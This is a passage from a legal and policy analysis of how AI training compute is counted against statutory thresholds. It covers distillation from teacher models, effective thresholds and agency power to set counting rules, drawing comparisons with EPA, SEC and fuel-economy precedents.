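The teacher's training is a much bigger problem. The 4E091 notes include it no matter who did it, so a company's count can depend on a figure that only its rival knows. The rule also has the largest proportional effect on small students. Suppose a company trains a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^22 operations, and buys a little more than 100 billion of those tokens from the owner of the teacher in the example. At $10 per million tokens, the data would cost about $1 million. The student's count would rise to just over 3 × 10^26, about 10,000 times its own training compute.

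The entry separately excludes models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. This exclusion might not help the company, because it uses the same defined term, "operations," and the student model's inherited total probably applies there too.

If several unpublished teachers contribute, only the training of the one trained with the most operations counts under the notes. Three teachers trained with 3 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^26 operations, each supplying 12 percent of the student's training, would add 3 × 10^26. The result is less clear if each supplies 8 percent, because no single teacher passes the 10 percent test but the sentence on multiple teachers could be read as applying to their combined 24 percent. If it does not apply, a developer could avoid the rule by spreading its purchases across suppliers. Using several versions of one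 model would not avoid the rule, because checkpoints (saved stages of training) and fine-tuned variants of a model count as a single teacher under the notes.

A teacher model may itself have been trained with the help of other models. The notes forbid counting the same operation twice and give an example in which model A helps train models B and C, which then help train model D. Suppose the models' own training took 6 × 10^25 operations for A, 2 × 10^25 for B, 3 × 10^25 for C and 5 × 10^24 for D. Suppose also that all four models are unpublished, each teacher passes the 10 percent test, and generating the synthetic data took few enough operations to ignore.

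| Method of counting D | Total |
|---|---|
| Add B's and C's full totals, counting A twice | 1.75 × 10^26 |
| Add every model once | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Add only the teacher with the larger total (C, including A) | 9.5 × 10^25 |

The ban on double counting rules out the first method. The instruction to count only the largest teacher suggests the third, but the example of A, B, C and D can be read as supporting the second. Whether D reaches 10^26 depends on which of these two methods is used. An agency that adopted these notes would have to say which instruction takes priority.

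A company can also keep a teacher's training out of the count by publishing an intermediate model. If it used a secret teacher to train a small model, published the small model's weights, and then used that model to generate data for a third, neither the small model's training nor the teacher's would count under the notes, even if the teacher stayed secret.

The Commission avoids most of these difficulties by adding up the operations used to generate all the private data, regardless of the number of teacher models. It doesn't have to trace how those models were trained.

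### Who could know the figures

An auditor trying to trace a student model's teacher would need information from two companies with little reason to cooperate. The teacher's owner knows how much compute was used to train the teacher and can see what customers asked it, but only the student's developer knows which of the answers were used for training.

Public disputes show that each side has incomplete knowledge. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both claims come from competitors, and even if they are accurate, a developer cannot tell from its conversation logs which answers ended up in a training set or how often a student model was trained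 on them.

The Anthropic figures also suggest that even large-scale distillation can involve relatively few operations. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. Even if one company had used them all, they would make up roughly 0.1 percent of a training set of 30 trillion tokens, far too little to trigger the 10 percent rule. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters would need about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to generate the 32 billion tokens.

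A student model's developer may also have legal reasons not to disclose its teacher. OpenAI and other companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models, so a developer that named its teacher to a regulator could be admitting that it broke a contract. A developer that used false accounts would be unlikely to name the teacher at all. An agency could require developers to record each source of synthetic data and the number of tokens it supplied. Honest developers could do this easily, but the agency would have trouble detecting a false record without the teacher's logs.

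### Whether to count the teacher

The best argument for counting the teacher's training is that excluding it would let developers avoid the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, trained above the threshold but never released. The developer sells only a student, which can come close to the teacher's abilities while staying below the threshold. In the example, the public would use a model with a reported count of 5 × 10^25 operations, although the developer had performed 3.5 × 10^26 to produce it.

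The duties this developer escapes vary by law. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, released or not. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments. But it must publish a pre-release report only for frontier models, so it would owe none for the student. In Europe, the developer might escape more duties, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The developer could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher used only to make training data.

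Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the distillation loophole. One would cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that saving at up to tenfold, which would lower the American threshold to 10^25. The experiment they cite found a 2.5-fold saving, which would lower it only to 4 × 10^25. A single discount would be too large for some students and too small for others, and it would openly change the threshold itself.

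Counting the teacher's training compute would push many models that pose little risk over the threshold. One teacher can supply data for thousands of students, including small models that summarize documents or answer customers' questions, and the teacher's entire compute could be added to each student's total. A company might then avoid synthetic data even when the data would make a model safer, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. If the teacher belongs to someone else, the company may have no way to obtain the compute figure the law requires.

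These objections are much weaker when the same developer trained both models. That developer has the records for both, chose to keep the teacher private, and is the kind of developer the incognito argument describes. A reasonable rule would therefore count all private data generation, and add the teacher's training only if the student's developer or an affiliated company did it. To cover distillation that uses little compute, the rule would need a limit below 10 percent or a test based on capability. It would still miss a company that distilled a rival's model, but a rule that depended on the rival's secret figures would probably miss it too. The rule would also multiply some counts by seven, which raises the separate question of whether an agency could lawfully adopt it.

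### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature first tried to cover distilled models with a separate definition instead of counting the teacher's operations. The bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model whose own compute cost was more than $5 million.

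The student therefore took on the teacher's legal status, but the teacher's training compute was not added to the student's. A regulator would have needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model, which is easier to establish than its exact training compute. The $5 million minimum also exempted small students. It applied to the cost of the final training run at average cloud prices, so it left out the cost of generating the data. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.664 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have cost about $5.3 million, just above the minimum, while the s1 training run would have cost about $14.

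The definition of distillation had other gaps. It required a "larger" teacher and a "smaller" student with similar or equivalent capabilities, so it excluded a student as large as its teacher. The bill did not specify whether size meant total or active parameters, and a mixture-of-experts student could be larger than a dense teacher by one count and smaller by the other. The definition covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples, so a developer that used the teacher to score a student's attempts in reinforcement learning could argue that the clause did not apply. The clause also covered only direct students of models that met the 10^26 test, not students of those students.

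The bill's reach was even narrower in practice, because its duties applied only to "large developers," meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill, even though the result was a frontier model. A company that had trained its own secret teacher model would usually have met the spending test.

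Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley notes that the amendment dropped the distillation clause. The remaining rule on later training does not easily cover a teacher model's training, because it applies to modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and the student's developer does not normally modify the teacher.

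Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use other developers' models, including through paid interfaces, are not frontier developers. A company that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers does more than use the teacher, but it becomes a frontier developer only if the compute counted for the student exceeds 10^26 operations.

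New York's new office could reasonably include data generation in that count, since a developer that runs a teacher to make training data is using computing power to train the student. It would have more trouble adding the teacher's own training. The legislature removed a clause on distillation, which a court could treat as a decision to exclude teachers. The office could answer that the legislature replaced the whole definition to match California's and may not have rejected the idea. But the old clause never added a teacher's operations to a student's total, so even its history gives the office little support for adding them.

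## The difference between a new counting rule and a new threshold

Counting the teacher's training raised the hypothetical student's total from 5 × 10^25 operations to 3.5 × 10^26. Such a rule would leave the statutory threshold at 10^26 but bring developers like this one under the law with far less computation than before. The developer could therefore argue that the agency had lowered the threshold, even if the agency said it had only decided how to count.

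### The effective threshold

Suppose a run has a total of C operations under the old counting rule, and a new rule multiplies that total by r. The statutory number is T. The law now covers the model if rC is greater than T, which is the same as:

C > T/r

If a new rule multiplies a model's compute count by r, a statutory threshold of T has the same effect as a threshold of T/r under the old rule. This is the effective threshold. For a statutory threshold of 10^26, it is about 1.4 × 10^25 if r is 7 and 4 × 10^26 if r is 0.25.

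A few rules have the same r for every run. If an agency announced that a fused multiply-add counts as one operation instead of two, practically every total would halve, which would have the same effect as amending the statute to 2 × 10^26. But most rules affect only part of the work. If a rule gives weight w to operations that make up a share s of the old total, then r = 1 − s + ws. If it adds A operations that nobody counted before, r = 1 + A/C. Under a rule that counts 4-bit operations as a quarter each, a run with 85 percent of its operations at 4 bits and the rest at 16 has an r of about 0.36 and an effective threshold of about 2.8 × 10^26.

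The table applies this to rules from the earlier sections, with a statutory number of 10^26.

| New rule | Training run | r | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit length, 16-bit reference | All 4-bit | 0.25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Bit length, 16-bit reference | All 16-bit | 1 | 10^26 |
| Bit length, 8-bit reference | All 16-bit | 2 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's training included | Student with a count of 5 × 10^25 | 7 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
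| Teacher's training included | Small student with a count of 3 × 10^22 | About 10,000 | About 10^22 |
| Total parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | About 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Total parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | About 3 × 10^24 |

A large r does not always change a model's legal position. Counting total parameters would bring V4-Pro under an American law but leave DeepSeek-V3 outside it, even though DeepSeek-V3 has an r of 18.

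Because r differs between runs, a counting rule can also change which models the law covers without changing how many. Suppose model A took 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, and model B took 1.8 × 10^26 at 4 bits. If all operations count equally, the law covers only B. If the agency weights operations by bit length with an 8-bit reference, A's total becomes 1.2 × 10^26 and B's becomes 9 × 10^25, so the law covers only A. A legislature that kept equal counting could not get this result by changing the threshold, because any threshold low enough to include A would also include B. In this respect, an agency that can choose the weights has more power over coverage than one that can only change the threshold.

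### Three tests for a counting rule

An agency can change the effective threshold a lot just by correcting a mistake, so the size of the change doesn't by itself show whether a new counting rule is a correction or a disguised amendment. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what the rule describes, which existing models it affects and why the agency adopted it.

A counting rule should describe computation that took place. A rule based on total parameters fails to do this because it includes idle experts, which perform no operations. A rule that weights operations by bit length is harder to judge. A developer's logs would record a 4-bit multiplication, but not that it was a quarter of an operation. Bit length is at least a physical property of the calculation, although it does not measure the number of steps.

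The rule should also leave the coverage of models known at enactment roughly unchanged. The legislature presumably chose 10^26 with some idea of which models were above and below it. To apply this coverage test, the agency would list the large models that existed when the legislature voted, count each one by the usual method of the time and by the proposed rule, and compare the results. But a statute with no counting rule gives the agency no official baseline, and published estimates are often incomplete.

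Finally, the agency's reasons should concern measurement, not who ought to be regulated. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, and that reason passes this test. An exemption for small companies would fail it, even if the agency wrote it as an instruction to ignore some of their operations. Agencies can disguise their motives, because a good lawyer can usually find a measurement reason for a rule. Still, an agency has to publish and defend its reasons, so a court will at least have a record to examine.

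These tests can give different results. Suppose an agency first tells developers to use 6ND, then requires them to add the arithmetic for attention, which the formula omits. For the wide model described earlier, trained on passages of 131,072 tokens, r is about 1.67 and the effective threshold falls to 6 × 10^25. The new rule passes the description test because the added computation took place, and the agency's reason for the change is accuracy. But if a model known at enactment had a total of 7 × 10^25 by the short formula, it now has about 1.17 × 10^26, and the rule fails the coverage test. The description test should prevail here because the developer had used more than 10^26 operations all along, and the agency's first formula had missed some of them.

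Bit-length weighting with a 16-bit reference creates the opposite conflict. If developers had trained every model on the list at 16 bits, the rule would change none of their totals and so pass the coverage test, but only because the list predates 4-bit training. It would still raise the effective threshold to 4 × 10^26 for later models trained at 4 bits. An agency should therefore have to explain a rule that fails the coverage test, but passing the test proves little about how the rule will affect future models.

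### Why the EPA could not change 100 tons to 100,000

The closest American precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or modify a factory, power plant or other stationary source that has the potential to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant," or 100 tons for some types of source. A separate program requires an operating permit at 100 tons a year. In 2007, the Court held that the Act's general definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then regulated these gases from new vehicles and concluded that they now counted toward the thresholds for both permits.

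Sources emit far more greenhouse gas than conventional pollution, so applying the statutory figures to greenhouse gases would have covered large office buildings, hotels and shops. The EPA expected applications for construction permits to rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing operating permits to rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million. In the Tailoring Rule of 2010, it set a trigger of 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases, 1,000 times one statutory figure and 400 times the other. The EPA said it might lower the trigger later, though not below 50,000 tons in the next step.

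Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that it was hard to imagine a less ambiguous statutory term than a precise numerical threshold. An agency can settle questions that a statute leaves open, but it cannot replace clear terms just because they work badly in practice. An agency short of staff can choose which cases to pursue, but the Tailoring Rule went further and declared that sources above the statutory figures needed no permit. The Court also objected to the EPA's plan to keep deciding how many small sources to regulate. In the Court's view, the EPA should have realized from the need to rewrite the figures that it had misread the Act.

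The rule would also fail the reasons test. The EPA chose 100,000 tons to keep the permit programs limited to a fairly small number of large industrial sources, and it did not claim that this figure was a more accurate measurement of 100 tons.

The Court was much more willing to let the EPA decide which emissions to count. Since 1978, the EPA had read "any air pollutant" in the construction-permit trigger to mean only pollutants it regulated, although the Act's general definition covers almost anything that enters the air. The Court called this narrower reading appropriate and found that the text also allowed the EPA to leave greenhouse gases out of the triggers. The EPA measured these gases in carbon dioxide equivalents, which weight each gas by its warming potential. The Court described this method without criticizing it, but did not need to rule on it.

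Leaving greenhouse gases out gives each ton a weight of zero, which changes coverage more than the Tailoring Rule did. The EPA could also have kept the 100-ton figure and counted each ton of greenhouse gas as a thousandth of a ton, which would have reproduced its 100,000-ton trigger exactly. The Court would almost certainly have rejected that too. A weight of zero can come from interpreting the statute, since "air pollutant" can have different meanings in a general definition and a permit program, but the EPA could have arrived at a weight of one-thousandth only by deciding how many sources it wanted to regulate and working backward.

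A court reviewing a compute rule would therefore consider the rule's basis as well as the size of r. It could uphold a rule with a large effect if the rule followed from the meaning of "operation" or "train," but reject one with a smaller effect if the agency had chosen the weight to get the coverage it wanted.

### What an express power to count adds

The Clean Air Act did not expressly let the EPA decide how much each ton of a pollutant should count, whereas the model clause lets the agency decide which operations count and "with what weight." The U.S. Supreme Court also decided the EPA case under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

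But a judge may find that the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. The Court cited a labor law that exempts certain workers who provide companionship services, as the Secretary of Labor defines those terms. It also cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard," as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. When Congress delegates a definition in this way, the judge decides where the agency's power ends and checks that the agency used it reasonably.

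Without such a clause, a court would decide for itself whether a 4-bit step is a full operation, and would follow the agency's view only if it found it persuasive. Under *Loper Bright*, an interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. An agency that announced equal counting in its first year would therefore have a stronger case than one that announced it after several years of counting differently. *Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it would apply to a federal agency under the model clause. A New York court reviewing rules from the state's new office would apply New York law.

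The model clause lets the agency choose weights but forbids it to change the number, and a court would have to reconcile these two instructions to find the limits of the agency's power. If any weight other than one counted as changing the number, the agency could not use its power to choose weights. But if every weight were allowed, the agency could count each operation as a hundredth and raise the effective threshold to 10^28, which would make the ban useless. The most sensible reading is that the agency can give different weights to different kinds of operation but cannot change the weight of the ordinary operation that the legislature had in mind. For a statute that copied its figure from the 2023 executive order, that was probably a 16-bit operation.

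Other laws support a strict reading of the ban, because their drafters said so when they wanted an agency to be able to change the number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110 was only a placeholder. The order required the Department of Commerce to define its own technical conditions and update them regularly. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the bill's $100 million cost test. The paper also says that an agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it.

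Congress sometimes delegates much more. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites a pesticide law that defines "pest" to include any organism the EPA's administrator declares to be one. Under a clause like that, an agency could extend coverage openly, without having to present the decision as a matter of counting.

### Whether the number limits the agency

A developer could also argue that the model clause gives the agency so much power that it is unconstitutional. Congress cannot transfer its legislative power to an agency, but it can let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle," meaning a general policy to pursue and limits on the agency's authority.

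In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, low-income households, schools and others. The statute sets no dollar limit and requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount. The challengers argued that only a number, such as a cap or a tax rate, would restrain the agency. The Court disagreed and upheld the program. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, and it observed that a statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but hardly restrain the agency.

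By this reasoning, the model clause is weak because an agency free to choose the weights could use r to put the effective threshold almost anywhere, even though the figure of 10^26 is fixed. The limit has to come from standards for choosing the weights, and the clause contains none. The FCC's statute does better. It describes the subsidized services as an "evolving" set, but it requires the FCC to consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether most residential customers already have it, and whether companies are deploying it in public networks.

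The model clause would probably survive a nondelegation challenge anyway. The Court requires less guidance for narrow technical matters than for rules that affect the whole economy, and its example of a narrow matter is the definition of a "country elevator," a type of grain store. It also looks for standards in the rest of a statute, so a statement of purpose could help. The Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum with no criterion for doing so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for entire industries. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax," although it notes that four justices signaled support for a stricter version in an earlier case. A judge troubled by the open-ended power over weights would be more likely to read it narrowly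 than to strike it down.

The major questions doctrine, which the Court also used against the EPA, is another possible obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining "frontier AI" could qualify in some contexts. A weight for 4-bit operations seems too narrow to qualify, and the model clause expressly authorizes weights. A rule that brought thousands of small student models under the law would be more vulnerable, because it would look more like the EPA's extension of permits to hotels and shops.

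### Changing the method during a training run

A federal agency must not act arbitrarily, even within its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that this deferential standard still applies to policy choices that Congress delegated to an agency. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must consider the relevant evidence, explain how it supports the decision, and avoid relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The reasons test therefore has some legal force. If the record showed that an agency had picked a weight to cover a particular company, a court could set the rule aside even though the statute allowed weights.

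An agency may change its policy, but *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) requires it to acknowledge the change and give good reasons. It must explain itself more fully if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Developers of large models could argue strongly that they have, because they plan training runs long in advance and the runs can take months.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations under a rule that excludes recomputation. Halfway through the run, the agency starts counting recomputation. If the developer recomputes all its activations, the total rises by a third, to about 1.07 × 10^26. The agency could defend the new rule by pointing out that the chips performed those operations. It would still have to explain why it had excluded them before, and why the change should apply to a run that the developer could not easily redesign.

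Developers get some warning of a new rule because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before making the rule binding. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates of six months to more than four years for the whole process, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Small updates may take less time, and an agency can skip the comment period for good cause, such as an urgent threat to national security. Congress can also set a faster procedure.

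### Three rules under the model clause

Weighting operations by bit length, counting teacher models and counting total parameters would all change the effective threshold for some models, but some of these rules would be easier to defend than others.

| Rule | Does it describe computation that took place? | Does it preserve coverage at enactment? | Do the reasons concern measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
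| Bit length, 16-bit reference | Partly, because it measures bits as well as steps | Yes, for 16-bit runs | Yes, if the aim is to track hardware use |
| Bit length, 8-bit reference | Partly, for the same reason | No, because 16-bit totals double | Doubtful |
| Counting the developer's own teacher | Yes | No, for some students of private teachers | Partly, because the aim is to prevent evasion |
| Total parameters | No | No, for some large sparse models | No, because the aim is to reflect capability |

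Bit-length weighting with a 16-bit reference has the clearest basis in the clause, because the agency may choose weights and a 16-bit operation would still count as one. The agency would have difficulty explaining why a 4-bit operation should count as only a quarter when training with 4-bit operations reduces quality so little. It could answer that it is measuring hardware use, and a court applying a deferential standard might accept that, although the agency would still not have explained why a safety law should track hardware use. An 8-bit reference should fail even with the express power to choose weights, because it would double the count for 16-bit operations, which the legislature probably had in mind.

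Counting the teacher's training operations may not fit the clause's first sentence, which defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that it trained the student using the teacher's answers, and that the teacher's own training is too remote to count. But the next sentence lets the agency decide which operations count, and the teacher's operations did take place. Preventing evasion is partly a reason about who should be regulated, but when the same developer trained both models, counting the teacher also upholds the legislature's threshold, because that developer did perform more than 10^26 operations. A court would probably uphold a rule limited to such cases, though this is less certain than for an ordinary measurement rule.

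A rule that counted every teacher model, including those owned by rivals, would be much harder to defend. It would cover even very small student models, so the agency would soon have to write exemptions to keep the law workable. When the EPA needed a similar fix, the Supreme Court treated that need as evidence that the EPA had misread its statute.

If the rule used total parameters, the agency could not claim to be deciding which operations count. It could describe the rule as giving more weight to each operation in a sparse model. Each operation in a dense model would still count as one, so the agency could say it had not rescaled the ordinary operation. But two identical multiplications would have different weights because of parameters that neither one used.

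A court would probably reject the total-parameter rule, even under a clause that mentions weights. The agency's best argument is that sparse models are more capable than other models trained with the same number of operations. That is a reason to regulate sparse models, but it doesn't make total parameters a measure of the computation used to train them. The California Senate wrote a separate test for capability in the version of SB 1047 it passed in May 2024, which also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

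### The European limit on delegation

European law sets a different limit on delegation. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016), a legislative act may let the Commission supplement or amend only the act's "non-essential elements." The legislature must decide the essential elements itself, and the act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

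The legislature treated the threshold of 10^25 operations as non-essential by letting the Commission amend it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of July 27, 2026, still requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the figure as an "initial" one that should change over time. This makes sense because the figure only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Having those capabilities is the underlying test, and the choice of that test is a better candidate for an essential element.

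A European dispute over a new counting rule would therefore be more about procedure than about whether the Commission may move the threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to use a delegated act to change 10^25, and Parliament can block such an act by a majority of its members, or the Council by a qualified majority. Suppose the Commission instead revised its guidelines to include the training of parent models. For the student in the example, r would be 7 and the effective threshold would fall from 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^24, and neither body would have a chance to object. A provider could argue that the Commission had amended the threshold by the wrong route. Since the guidelines are not binding, the Court of Justice would probably hear that argument only after the Commission had tried to enforce the new count against someone.

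## Other statutes that fix a number and delegate the counting

Congress has set figures in law before and left agencies to decide how to measure them. One law makes companies report to the public once they have enough shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides who counts as a shareholder. The EPA measures the fuel economy of cars, and the Department of Energy writes the tests for household appliances.

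Congress limited each agency differently. The SEC may define how it counts to prevent circumvention. The EPA may change its tests for passenger cars only if the results stay comparable with those of 1975. The Department of Energy may change an appliance test, but if the results change, it must adjust the energy standard to match. The last two limits are comparability clauses. Such clauses require either that a new measuring method give results comparable to the old one's or that the agency adjust the standard.

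### Who counts as a shareholder

Companies listed on an American stock exchange have to register with the SEC and publish regular financial reports. In 1964, Congress extended these duties to large unlisted companies through section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. According to the SEC, the original test covered companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 holders "of record" for one class of shares.

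A holder of record is whoever appears on the company's list of shareholders. People who buy through a broker usually leave the shares in the broker's name, known as the street name, which makes the broker the holder of record. The investor is the beneficial owner, who receives the dividends and can sell the shares. Section 12(g)(5), in the text the SEC publishes, lets the agency define "held of record" as it finds necessary or appropriate "in order to prevent circumvention."

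The SEC used this power in 1965 to adopt Rule 12g5-1, which its staff call "the counting rule" in an answer reproduced in PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* Companies count the names on their records, so a broker with 10,000 customers counts as one holder. The staff add that companies count each broker and bank that holds shares through a central depository such as Cede & Co., rather than counting the depository as a single holder.

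The rule also has an anti-evasion clause. A company must count the beneficial owners if it knows, or has reason to know, that people are using some form of ownership primarily to get around section 12(g). For example, a company could not have 1,000 investors buy its shares through a shell company and then report a single holder.

As more investors left their shares with brokers, the count of holders of record fell further behind the number of people who owned shares. Suppose a company has 300 investors on its own list and another 6,000 who hold through 40 brokers. It has 6,300 beneficial owners, more than twelve times the original threshold of 500, but only 340 holders of record. The shift to brokers could therefore reduce the number of companies the law covered without any action by Congress or the SEC.

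The count also gave companies a way to stop reporting. Before 2012, a company could end its registration once it had fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets had stayed at or below $10 million for three years. The company in the example could do this by losing only 41 of its 340 record holders, while keeping nearly all its investors. According to ThinkAdvisor (2003), petitioners to the SEC claimed that 24 companies had left the reporting system since the start of that year in ways that suggested manipulation. They wanted the SEC to count beneficial owners. The anti-evasion clause did little to help, because most investors use brokers for convenience, not to get around securities law.

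The SEC kept its counting rule, although it had said in the 1960s that it would consider including brokers' customers in the light of experience. It did raise the asset threshold from the $1 million that Congress wrote into the statute. It did so openly, under a separate power to grant exemptions, rather than by redefining how assets were counted. By 2012, according to an SEC staff study, the Act and the agency's rules together required registration at 500 holders and $10 million in assets.

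Congress changed the shareholder number in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. A company must now register if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors, according to the rule that carried out the change (SEC, 2016). Accredited investors are, roughly, institutions and people wealthy enough that the law presumes they can look after themselves. An amendment recorded in the U.S. Code also excludes from the count people who received their shares through an employee compensation plan, so a start-up can give shares to its staff without moving closer to the threshold.

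The JOBS Act also required the SEC's staff to study whether the agency needed new tools to enforce the anti-evasion clause. According to *SEC Special JOBS Act Report on Issuer Registration under Section 12(g)*, the staff reviewed the clause's history and past enforcement but made no recommendations.

In 2021, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested that the agency reconsider how companies count holders, because the number of record holders often has little to do with the number of investors. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, a law review article, describes section 12(g) as a key tool for an agency that wanted more control over "unicorns," private companies worth more than $1 billion. Suppose a unicorn has 400 holders of record, 30 of which are investment funds with 80 investors each. If the company had to count the funds' investors instead of the funds, it would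 have 370 + (30 × 80), or 2,770, holders, about 6.9 times as many. For a company with this mix of owners, the effective threshold would fall from 2,000 record holders to about 290.

Opponents of such a change can argue that Congress chose 2,000 in 2012 knowing that the SEC counted record holders, and that a new definition could undo most or all of the increase. Supporters can answer that Congress left the SEC's power to define the term in place. But that power is meant to prevent circumvention. Looking through the 30 funds does that if they exist to keep the company's count low. The SEC would have a harder time explaining what it was preventing if the funds exist because small investors want a professional manager. The SEC has not adopted the change, so it remains uncertain how much that purpose limits its power.

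### Keeping car tests comparable with 1975

The Department of Transportation sets the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which apply to the average of each manufacturer's fleet. The EPA tests the cars, and the Department of Energy decides how much electricity counts as a gallon of gasoline. Congress set the first goal itself in 1975, when it required manufacturers to double the fuel economy of new cars within ten years. It also set the threshold for the "gas guzzler" tax, which buyers pay on new cars that get less than 22.5 miles per gallon, as measured by the EPA.

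An agency that runs the test can make these figures easier or harder to meet. If a new procedure raised every car's score by 10 percent, a 21 mpg car would score 23.1 mpg and escape the tax without using any less fuel. Congress addressed this in the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy*, which requires the EPA to test passenger cars with the procedures it used for model year 1975 or with "procedures that give comparable results." The 1975 procedures weight city driving at 55 percent and highway driving at 45 percent.

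The first big dispute over the clause began in 1979, when two manufacturers complained that changes to the tests since 1975 had lowered their scores. The EPA refused to adjust the scores. General Motors and Ford went to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which in 1982 ordered the agency to hold a rulemaking on the question. Even small corrections were valuable, because a manufacturer then paid $5 per car for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet fell short. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 0.3 mpg owed $15 million.

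In 1985, the EPA raised each affected manufacturer's past scores by a separate amount and set out a method for handling later changes. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the agency's conduct that year and found that the EPA had not exceeded its authority to change the tests but should use formal procedures in future (GAO 1985). A second GAO opinion, *Comments on EPA Execution of Fuel Economy Testing* (1985), said that the statute required the EPA to establish test procedures by rule, so the agency could not routinely change them informally.

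The Center for Auto Safety and three other groups then sued because the EPA had compensated manufacturers for changes that hurt them but had not retroactively corrected for changes that helped them. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1986), a D.C. Circuit panel considered two such changes, and Chief Judge Patricia Wald wrote its opinion.

The dispute over road load concerned the resistance a car meets at 50 miles per hour, which technicians must reproduce on laboratory rollers. In 1975, most manufacturers took the setting from a table based on the car's weight. The EPA later let them calculate it from how the car slowed while coasting, which gave streamlined cars credit for their shape. The panel saw no need for a correction because a streamlined car does save fuel on the road, and another method available in 1975 had also given credit for shape, although few manufacturers used it.

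The panel took the opposite view of mileage. A new car's fuel economy improves as its parts wear in, and the gain lasts until the car has covered 20,000 to 30,000 miles. Most of the 1975 data came from cars with about 4,000 miles on them. From 1976, the EPA let manufacturers test cars with up to 10,000 miles, because reusing test cars saved money. Scores rose although the cars were no better. The EPA conceded that this eased the standard, but it corrected only future results, saying that manufacturers had relied on a method it had allowed. The panel ordered it to correct past results too, reasoning that manufacturers could keep the money they had saved on testing but not the accidental gain in their scores.

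The full court later vacated the panel's decision in order to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but it is still a useful account of what comparability could mean. Under the panel's reading, the EPA could adopt a better test and let cars score higher if the gains were real, as with the streamlined shapes, but it had to remove gains that came only from the test.

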